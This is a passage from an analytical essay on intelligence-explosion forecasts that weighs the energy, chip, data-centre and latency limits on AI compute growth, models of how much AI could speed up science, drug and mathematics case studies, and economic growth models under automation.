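Forethought uses the energy available to power chips to estimate how much chip production could grow. As of early 2025, data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and AI accounted for 10–20% of that, so AI used between 0.1% and 0.3%. Raising this share a hundredfold would bring it to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could then increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to five.

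The 3,000-fold increase in energy use is a physical ceiling rather than a practical target. The Earth intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 8,500 times the 20 or so terawatts of energy people use. A 3,000-fold increase would mean capturing more than a third of all the sunlight reaching Earth, including what falls on oceans and clouds. The estimate of AI's share is out of date. The number of chips has grown much faster than their efficiency since it was made, so AI companies have already used up some of the hundredfold increase.

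The nine further orders of magnitude come from collecting energy beyond the Earth. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly two billion times what the Earth intercepts. To capture all of it, people or machines would have to surround the Sun with collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that forecasters rarely work out how hard such things would be to build. We can't tell from the Sun's output alone whether anyone could collect it in a decade or in ten thousand years.

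### Adding up the limits

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines these limits for three versions of the feedback loop. In a software explosion, AI improves only software. In an "AI-technology" explosion, it also does the research behind new chips, and in a "full-stack" explosion, AI and robots build the chip factories as well. The last column uses 9 orders of magnitude for software, based on training runs of 10²⁶ operations, instead of Forethought's 12.

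| Explosion | Slowest step | Forethought's total | With 9 orders for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about 3 months) | 12 orders | 9 orders |
| AI-technology | Making new chips (many months) | 18 orders | 15 orders |
| Full-stack, energy from Earth | Building factories (years) | 23 orders | 20 orders |
| Full-stack, all the Sun's output | Building factories (years) | 32 orders | 29 orders |

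The totals are accurate to within a few orders of magnitude at best. Rounding alone removes one order, because Forethought rounds 6.5 orders for chips down to six and 5.5 for production down to five. If chips never get past the CMOS limit, every total except the first falls by about four more. Even then, a millionfold gain is a small part of what physics seems to allow for the full stack, so the physical limits of the whole system can't prevent one.

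The speed of light would also make the Sun's energy less useful for AI than the table suggests. Collectors around the Sun at the Earth's distance would be up to 16 light-minutes apart. They could power billions of separate data centres, but those data centres couldn't work together on a training run whose chips must exchange results many times a second. Most of the last nine orders of magnitude could therefore be used only to run more copies or train separate models, not to train one much larger model.

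### Power and factories

Companies run into the limits of what they can build long before they run out of sunlight. In September 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. By November, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data centre estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value and exclude cooling, which adds roughly another 20–40%.

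The electricity needed to run a million times the computing power of Colossus 2 would depend almost entirely on the chips used.

| Chips | Power for a million times Colossus 2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 946 terawatts | Nearly 50 times all the energy people use |
| At the CMOS limit (207 times better) | 4.6 terawatts | More than the world's electricity supply |
| At Landauer's limit (6.5 orders better) | 0.0003 terawatts | A third of Colossus 2 |

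The first two rows rule out gaining six orders of magnitude from hardware in anything close to a year. The last row shows why the theoretical limit on chips matters so much in the long run, but nobody knows how to build a chip at that limit.

Actual sites are growing by much smaller factors. The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, a little over twice the size of today's largest. Computing power is growing faster than electrical power because newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. At this pace, a millionfold increase, which is 20 doublings, would take almost 12 years.

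AI companies can afford the power they need, but they struggle to get it quickly. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 that five years of electricity for an H100 would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. At the same 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, Colossus 2's computing equipment would use about $4 billion of electricity in five years, while the site cost $35.8 billion to build. A company could easily pay more for electricity, but that wouldn't get a grid operator to build a new line in a month. xAI installed gas turbines to get the site running sooner, and put them across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

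Abundant AI labour could speed up construction, but energy would still limit growth. A solar panel takes time to produce as much energy as was used to make it. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* points out that an economy powered by such panels can't grow faster than this time allows, even if everything else is free.

Chip supply is also inflexible. A company that wants more chips than existing factories can make has to wait years for new factories. Even chips with a better design take many months to reach data centres in large numbers, because factories have to adapt their equipment and then produce a new stock.

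One company can increase its computing power faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. But a developer with a tenth of the world's chips would gain only one order of magnitude by acquiring all the rest. After that, its growth would depend on total production.

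### Moving data

Faster arithmetic helps only if the numbers arrive in time, and moving them takes more energy than calculating with them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu give typical figures of about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for one 16-bit operation and about 5,000 for reading a single bit from a processor's main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it once. Chips work efficiently only when they use each number hundreds of times each time they fetch it.

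A weakness in Forethought's estimate of 6.5 orders of magnitude for chips is that it counts only the bits erased in the calculation and leaves out the energy used by wires. If wires use half of a chip's energy, arithmetic that used no energy would only double the chip's efficiency. One study from 2004 found that wires accounted for about half of the energy that processors used for switching and communication, and their share has probably grown since. Smaller transistors use less energy, but the energy needed to charge a centimetre of wire has hardly changed, because its capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022. Designers can shorten the wires by placing memory and logic closer together, but they can't remove them.

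Moving data also takes time. An H100 completes 1.83 billion cycles a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. A signal in optical fibre needs about five microseconds, or more than 9,000 cycles, to cross a one-kilometre site. A larger data centre can do more work at once, but each exchange between its far ends takes longer.

That delay limits how fast a single AI worker can think. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 layers and is spread over many chips, which must exchange results twice per layer. If each exchange takes two microseconds, each token takes at least 0.4 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic is. The model could write at most 2,500 tokens a second, about 1,500 times the pace of Aschenbrenner's inner monologue. The 200 times human speed in Greenblatt's forecast is well below this limit, but a company that kept running fewer copies at higher speeds would eventually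 reach it. To go faster, its researchers would have to design models with fewer sequential steps or fit each model onto fewer chips.

### Do six orders fit inside software?

The physical limits probably leave room for six orders of magnitude, but the evidence supports only some of them. If the first AI to automate research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, the brain shows that four of the six orders are possible, and software would have to beat the brain's learning efficiency by a factor of 100 to reach the rest. If it takes 10²⁶, the brain accounts for only two, and the other four have to come from the list of gains beyond the brain, most of which are guesses. If every item on that list delivered only its minimum, the list would add 3.9 orders, bringing the total to about six with nothing to spare.

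Davidson and Houlden treat every ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude as equally likely, so a millionfold gain never exceeds the ceiling in their simulation. If we shift that range down by two orders of magnitude, to between 4 and 14, the chance that a millionfold gain exceeds the ceiling is one in five. Larger training runs on existing chips would lower that chance, and an error in the estimate for the brain could raise or lower it.

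A lower ceiling also slows progress before a company reaches it, because in their model the returns to research fall steadily along the way. We can repeat the hand calculation for their median company with the ceiling at nine years of AI progress instead of 11, and everything else the same:

| | Ceiling at 11 years | Ceiling at 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Software doublings in the first year | 35 | 32 |
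| Time to six orders, at 15-fold a year | 15 months | 20 months |
| Time to six orders, at tenfold a year | 26 months | Almost 5 years |

The first year hardly changes, since the company is still far from either ceiling for most of it. The last order of magnitude or two take much longer. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes similar possibilities. In its "rapid" scenario, software gains six orders of magnitude or more within months. In its "bumpy" scenario, software slows down after about three, and further progress has to wait for better chips and new factories. With a ceiling nine orders of magnitude away, the median company falls between the two. It makes about four years of AI progress in the first year. Its software could still improve a millionfold, but that would take more than a year.

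## How much faster would science and technology advance?

A company that gained six orders of magnitude of effective compute could put its AI workers on problems other than AI. In Greenblatt's example, it would have the equivalent of 4 billion workers, about 400 times the world's roughly ten million researchers. But they would mostly contribute thinking, and research also takes laboratories, materials and time.

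The best-known estimate is a century of technological progress in a decade. It comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a March 2025 Forethought paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. To illustrate that pace, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The Moon landing would then come less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific, and the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

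### The research effort it would take

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much research effort a century in a decade would need, and then argue that AI will supply far more. They use the same growth equation as the forecasts of software progress, but A now stands for technology in general and E for all research effort, human and AI:

growth rate of technology = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

They set β at 2.4 and λ at 0.75. This value of λ means that 100 times as much research effort makes progress about 30 times as fast. Both values come from work by Nicholas Bloom and other economists on the period from 1930 to 2015. Crowding might reduce the productivity of AI workers less than this. Extra human researchers add less partly because the most able people tend to go into research first, which isn't true of copies of a model.

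With these values the returns to research are 0.75/2.4, or about 0.3, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 for software. Better technology therefore can't keep accelerating its own development, and progress stays fast only while research effort keeps growing quickly.

Research effort normally grows by about 4% a year, which in this model improves technology by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. A decade at ten times that pace would take about 600 times as much research effort:

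1. Progress becomes ten times as fast if research effort jumps by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly. To keep up, effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which makes it 29 times as large after ten years.
3. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620.

The second step is slightly too low because growth compounds. An increase of 4% a year multiplies research effort by 50 over a normal century, and the same 50-fold growth has to happen in a compressed century. That brings the total to about 1,100. If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to grow even more, because most of the extra research comes late. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would then have to double every year, or grow about a thousandfold in all, and they use that figure later in the paper. Solving the equation exactly gives growth of about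 2,600-fold.

They expect AI to pass this mark easily. Their conservative scenario starts when AI research effort matches human effort. Training runs have stopped growing by then, and there is no software feedback loop. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million times over a decade.

To convert that into years of progress, we can use the fact that technology in this model depends only on the total research done so far, after a discount for crowding:

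1. After the discount, fivefold growth becomes 5^0.75, or 3.3-fold.
2. Over ten years, this adds up to as much research as 145,000 years at today's rate.
3. On the normal path, where discounted effort grows by about 3% a year, the same total takes about 285 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse get slightly more than 300 years, probably because they calculate in yearly steps. Returns diminish steeply under either estimate. The decade has nearly 4,000 times the growth in effort needed for a century of progress, but it yields less than three centuries of progress.

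### Equipment and waiting time

The calculation so far includes only the thinking that research requires. Researchers also need laboratories, equipment and people to operate them, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate the effect of both limits in their footnotes.

To account for equipment, they assume that thinking makes up 70% of research effort and physical inputs 30%, based on the share of research spending that goes to labour. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, AI has to supply roughly ten times as much thinking to compensate, so they raise the requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

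MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different equation for waiting time. AI workers would do the easily divided work first, so adding more of them would help less and less, and the pace of progress would rise only with the logarithm of research effort. If research effort grew ten-million-fold, progress would become about 13 times as fast, and they accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. The case is weaker than they suggest, because the pace would reach 13 times normal only at the end of the decade. The whole decade would bring about 70 years of progress, or less if ideas get harder to find.

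The table applies their equations to steady growth in research effort over a decade.

| Growth in research effort | Years of progress, thinking only | With fixed laboratories and equipment | With logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 82 | 47 | 36 |
| 10 millionfold | 285 | 174 | 70 |
| 10 billionfold | 449 | 285 | 96 |
| 100 trillionfold (their aggressive scenario) | 672 | 438 | 131 |

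The table has two middle rows because the paper gives two figures for growth in the conservative scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own table has ten millionfold, but their later text has ten billionfold. The first is evidently right, since it is the product of the 10,000-fold gain in algorithms and 1,000-fold gain in computing power that they list. The error makes AI's margin over the 10,000-fold requirement look like a factor of a million instead of a thousand. If laboratories are the only obstacle, the conclusion is the same, because even the smaller figure gives well over a century of progress. With logarithmic returns the error matters, because ten billionfold growth gives almost a century of progress and ten millionfold falls well short.

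Suppose all 4 billion of Greenblatt's worker-equivalents joined the world's researchers and were no more capable than them. Research effort would rise 400-fold at once. By the same equations, the first year would bring about 44 years of progress in the thinking-only version, 18 with fixed laboratories, or between five and six with logarithmic returns. On these assumptions, a millionfold gain in effective compute produces a 4,000-fold gain in AI labour but speeds up progress only 5- to 44-fold.

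MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for it. Simulations could replace some experiments, and AI workers could learn more from existing data. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to choose and design the most useful ones. Employers would also have good reason to move people from desk work into laboratories, and later to automate the laboratories with robots.

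Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that AI can already choose experiments better than good specialists. But their 2.3-fold gain is far from tenfold, and it comes from a field where many experiments take minutes.

The evidence for simulation is more impressive. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold did in one year. They acknowledge that a predicted structure is less informative than an experiment, which can also show how a protein interacts with other molecules.

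AI researchers as a group have been less confident about the timing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The answers had hardly changed since 2016.

### When some tasks stay slow

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) draws a different lesson from AlphaFold. AlphaFold made radical gains on one important task, but it hasn't by itself sped up drug design very much, because designing a drug involves many other tasks.

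In their allowance for equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. In Jones's model it can't, because he treats research as a large set of tasks and combines them using the harmonic mean, an average that depends most on the smallest values. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, well below the 0.83 to 1 that Davidson considers plausible for labour and compute in AI research.

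Under this assumption, the fastest possible progress follows a simple rule. If s is the share of current research spending that goes on tasks AI can't improve, then

maximum speed-up = 1/s²

In rich countries about two-thirds of research spending goes on labour, and the rest pays for machines, buildings and materials. The first four rows of the table are Jones's examples, and the last combines his assumptions.

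| What AI does infinitely well | Spending it can't improve | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.4 |
| All non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All non-labour tasks and a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All non-labour tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |
| Half of the non-labour tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 18 |

The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Even if AI were perfect at every non-labour task, a tenfold speed-up would be impossible until it took over about half of human tasks. If it took over 60% of them, machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as they are now to reach that speed-up, and at 80% they would have to be about ten times as productive. Even AI workers 6 standard deviations above the best human would add little in a field where they could not do most of the work.

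Jones's rule is compatible with a century of progress in a decade. If AI took over all the thinking and the physical side of research made up 30% of spending, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, progress could be up to 11 times as fast. But their 30% figure treats all paid labour as thinking, including the work of technicians who look after lab mice. If the physical share turned out to be half, progress could be at most four times as fast.

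The squared term is uncertain too. Jones bases it on his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that the harmonic mean fitted the typical field. But AI and laboratory equipment may not combine in the same way as people in a team, and a slightly weaker bottleneck makes a large difference. Jones also tries a version in which the speed-up is 1/s³, where a physical share of 30% allows 37 times the current pace.

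His model also assumes a fixed list of tasks. Researchers with unlimited help would change the list, for example by simulating a thousand designs and building one. On the other hand, he assumes that money saved on one task can speed up another, which isn't true of an experiment that takes a year no matter how much is spent on it.

Jones would also dispute that fast fields can make up for slow ones. He argues that the results of research combine much as research tasks do, so the slowest fields influence the total most. For instance, people cured of heart disease would still die of cancer or dementia. MacAskill and Moorhouse's average is reasonable for counting discoveries but poor for estimating how much longer people would live.

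### A proof and a drug

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged AI's mathematical ability to be at about the level of contest problems, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine describes the result as the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

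About ten weeks later, OpenAI published solutions to ten more problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had made progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade, and each solution cost less than $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for an existing model (Willison 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Henry Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the problems.

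These results can't be converted into a speed-up for mathematics as a whole, because OpenAI chose the problems and published the successes. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had also tried other major problems and failed. Solving ten problems that had each been stuck for a decade also isn't equivalent to doing a century of mathematics. But the results show how fast a field can move when nearly all of its work is thinking. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, and software can check a proof written in a suitable formal language without waiting for any physical process.

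Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that patients taking 60 milligrams a day in an earlier trial had gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity after 12 weeks. In September the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval.

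Insilico Medicine's schedule puts approval of its AI-developed drug in September 2030, four years after the first dose (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

| Stage | Planned dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating the last patients for 52 weeks and getting initial results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 |
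| Preparing the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 |
| Regulatory review | March to September 2030 | 6 |

Insilico identified TNIK as a target at the end of 2019, so approval would come almost 11 years later. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the company's fastest projects have produced a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months. After that, he said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if AI had designed rentosertib in an afternoon, the whole process would be at most about a seventh shorter.

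Biology determines only part of the time the later stages take, though. Enrolment takes more than half of the four years, and Insilico could shorten it by recruiting at many more hospitals than the 50 or so it plans to use. If enrolment, the application and the review each took a month, the trial would take 16 months instead of 48. Going much below that would require a shorter treatment period. AI might help find an early sign that a drug works, but researchers would have to show that the sign predicts how patients fare later, and regulators would have to accept it.

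AI could also increase the number of drugs in trials. If ten times as many good candidates entered trials every year, approvals would eventually come ten times as often, even if each drug still took years. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly say that fixed lags of a few years would delay the century of progress but not cancel it. But unless AI also got better at picking drugs that work, ten times as many trials would need about ten times as many patients, doctors and hospitals. The number of people who can run and take part in trials therefore probably matters more for medicine than the number of AI researchers.

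### Nanotechnology within a year?

A forecast of average progress doesn't show when any particular technology will arrive. Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay makes a more specific claim about the workforce at the end of the six orders of magnitude, which would be 20 million AI copies running at 200 times human speed, each about 6 SDs more capable than the best human. He thinks it about 50% likely that this workforce could, within a year, make progress as transformative as an extreme form of atomically precise manufacturing. This hypothetical technology, also called molecular nanotechnology, would build objects by placing individual atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires.

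Any technology as transformative as nanotechnology would satisfy the claim. He also lets the AI workers take indirect routes, such as rapidly building far more computers for simulations. He says he is very uncertain and that his view could change greatly. The essay describes the workers in detail but doesn't estimate how much work the technology would take.

In July 2026 Epoch AI criticised this gap in the wider debate. Its essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But forecasters then assume that enough capable workers could build almost anything within a few years, and hardly anyone has worked out how hard the technologies are. Epoch AI found only one public analysis of the kind it wants, Damon Binder's study of solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour. It proposes a method with three steps:

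1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State assumptions about the AI workers, such as their number, speed and access to equipment.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

People have sometimes judged correctly that a technology was feasible long before it existed. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples such as this one. The examples also show only that engineers can recognise a workable design early, which is easier than predicting how long it will take to build.

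Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI responds by starting with AIs at the level of top human experts, which are easier to imagine. If a billion of them could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, the analysis would at least show which extra abilities would make it possible.

Here is how the method might apply to atomically precise manufacturing.

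The first step is to define the technology as a machine that places molecules one by one according to a design, accurately enough to build working copies of its own parts. People can already position single atoms, as researchers at IBM did in 1989 when they arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, but they are still a long way from building such a machine.

The second step is to imagine Greenblatt's 20 million copies working with today's laboratories and human technicians, who carry out the experiments. Each copy does about 100 years of consecutive human thinking in a year, not counting the speedup he attributes to better coordination.

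The third step needs numbers that no one has. We can still see what the answer would depend on by splitting the work into thinking and experiments that have to follow one another:

time = (years of consecutive thinking / 100) + (number of successive experiments × length of each)

Suppose the project takes 40 years of consecutive thinking, which the AI workers finish in about five months. The table adds the time for the experiments. All the inputs are invented.

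| Successive experiments | One day each | One week each | One month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| 100 | 8 months | 2.3 years | 9 years |
| 500 | 1.8 years | 10 years | 42 years |

Only three of the nine cases fit into a year. Making the workers ten times faster would save about four and a half months in every case, but that wouldn't bring any of the other six under a year. Running experiments side by side doesn't help when each depends on the result of the one before. Better simulation would reduce the number of successive experiments, and laboratory robots would shorten each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose both remedies for research in general. A project that needs 500 weekly experiments could fit into a year only if simulation replaced about 470 of them, or if robots cut each one to about ten hours.

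Greenblatt's 50% could still be reasonable. The AI workers need only one transformative technology, and they could choose whichever needed the fewest slow experiments. They would also be much more capable than the human experts in Epoch AI's version, and might find designs that need less testing. However, most of the alternatives would also involve making new physical things, so if experiments were slow for one, they would probably be slow for many others.

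Eric Drexler worked out the physics of such machines in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, and 34 years later nobody has built one. That is only a weak reason to doubt that millions of AI workers could, because few people have tried. But even in the most generous version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, Greenblatt's workforce makes only 44 years of ordinary progress in its first year, and it isn't obvious that another 44 years would be enough. A chemist could narrow the uncertainty now by listing the reactions such a machine needs that nobody has yet demonstrated, and working out which of them depend on others being demonstrated first.

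## How fast could the economy and physical production grow?

A new technology raises incomes only once someone builds it in quantity, which takes factories, materials and workers as well as ideas. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1880. Electricity, computers and the internet did not change that rate for long. Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies the forecasts of software progress, expects AI to speed growth up only slowly. Other economists have models in which growth explodes within a decade.

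### Weak links

Suppose a factory has 100 workers. Half of them make bicycle frames, the other half assemble bicycles, and together they finish 50 bicycles a day. Then someone invents a machine that makes frames at no cost. The frame makers move to assembly, and output doubles to 100 a day. Output can't rise further until someone finds a faster way to assemble bicycles, however many frames the machine makes. Assembly has become a weak link, a task that limits total output no matter how fast the other tasks become.

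Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole US economy. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, a slightly weaker bottleneck than in the bicycle factory, where it is zero. If machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of national income that now pays for those tasks, and σ is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinitely good software would make the country less than 1% richer. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over mental work worth a third of national income, in which case output would rise by about 19% (they give 18%).

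If nothing else changes, everyone who used to do the mental work is left idle. If they all took up physical work instead, twice as many people would be doing it, and the same assumptions would give a gain of about 48%, which is still small for an unlimited supply of mental work.

The share of income that computers earn for their owners is evidence for weak links. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but its share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on them. The same figures are weaker evidence about a machine that keeps learning new jobs, because each job it took over would add to computers' share of income.

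### Seventy years of automation

No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool listed tasks that each industry has always needed, then estimated how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

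Combining this with official statistics, Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth therefore came from shifting tasks from people to machines. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

Their forecast adds a feedback loop, in which new ideas automate more tasks, including research tasks, and so lead to more ideas. They run it in two versions:

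- If automation continues as before, income per person is about 3% above its old trend in 2040 and 13% above it in 2060.
- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, when income is about 2.4 times its old trend. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The numbers are preliminary. An earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper put the gains in the slow case at 4% and 19%, and Jones's slides from May 2026 have 4% and 15%. These revisions hardly affect the argument, but an error in ChatGPT's history of automation could. Jones and Tonetti call that measurement "heroic". If machines had taken over tasks at half the estimated rate, the machines' lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of this explanation of past growth would no longer hold.

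The slow case is also close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, and growth explodes if that number is above 1. In the slow case the number is 0.95, so growth eventually settles at 19% a year, but it rises so gradually that it is still only 2.5% in 2075.

### Machines that make machines

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) examines what would happen if machines could do all the work of production. Today a company that keeps buying machines soon runs short of people to operate them. If machines needed no operators, their number could keep growing even without new inventions. For example, if each machine produced output worth half its cost every year, after wear and tear, and its owners spent 40% of the proceeds on more machines, the number of machines would grow by 20% a year.

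Land and natural resources can't multiply in this way, so Trammell and Korinek also work out growth with a fixed supply of them. In the long run,

growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − share of income earned by inputs that can multiply)

At present only capital can multiply, and it earns about a third of income. If technology improves by 1% a year, output per person grows by 1.5%. If machines could also replace workers, the only fixed inputs would be land and natural resources, which earn less than 5% of income. If their share were 5%, the same 1% improvement in technology would produce growth of 20% a year.

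This result is about automating production. Trammell and Korinek are less sure about the effect of automating research alone, which might speed up growth or might run into limits in the research process. A company that gained six orders of magnitude of effective compute would have automated AI research, and perhaps much other mental work, before anyone had built the robots needed to automate production.

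*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links research to the rest of the economy through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. In their analysis, growth is explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

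The loops can together make each round of improvement larger than the last, even if no single loop could, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each doubling of software quality leads to another 0.8 of a doubling through software research alone. That leads to 0.64, then 0.51, so the effect fades. But if better software also improves chips, which adds 0.15, and raises incomes that fund more research, which adds 0.1, the total is 1.05 and the rounds grow.

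In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Actual output can't become infinite, partly because of the minimum generation times that Ord describes. The more useful finding is that the acceleration needs little automation outside software to start. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if machines take over further tasks fast enough.

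### The last human tasks

Jones and Tonetti doubt that condition. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces the disagreement largely to weak links. Both sides accept that growth can explode once machines can do everything and stays limited while people remain essential. They disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last human tasks.

If machines kept taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the share of tasks that people do would fall from 19% in 2023 to 5% in about 2100. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would reach 5% around 2055. But a robot that could learn any manual job could take over most of the remaining tasks within a few years.

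Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, expects such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That point holds, since machines can make more power stations but not more people. The date for the robots is much harder to defend, because it assumes that AI's fast progress at computer tasks will carry over to physical ones and that robot hardware needs only fairly ordinary engineering. Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample, since people still do most of the driving more than 20 years after robot cars completed a desert race in 2005.

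*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, claims that most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that sufficiently capable robots won't exist. It cites an Epoch AI model in which a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 raises economic growth to 30% a year.

With more effective compute, AI workers could design better robots and write the software that controls them. If software is the main obstacle, a millionfold gain might remove it quickly, but someone would still have to manufacture the robots. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. If robots worked all 168 hours of the week, about 830 million of them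 could match those workers' hours. At the estimated rates, making that many would take from less than a year to more than eight years.

### Research or ordinary work?

Epoch AI's essay doubting a software explosion argues that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary jobs rather than research. Output per hour in the US has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988, and the essay credits research and development with 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly 20%. About half came from giving each worker more capital, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

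Labour in general matters far more to current output than research does. Adding 1% to the country's labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of adding 1% to research spending. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

The 20% figure probably understates research's contribution. Companies buy much of their new equipment because new technology has made it worth having, yet this accounting attributes the growth from that equipment to capital. Excluding capital's contribution, productivity grew by 0.8% a year, and research explains half of that. The figures also describe small changes, so we can't use them to predict what a hundredfold increase in research would do. Epoch AI accepts that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

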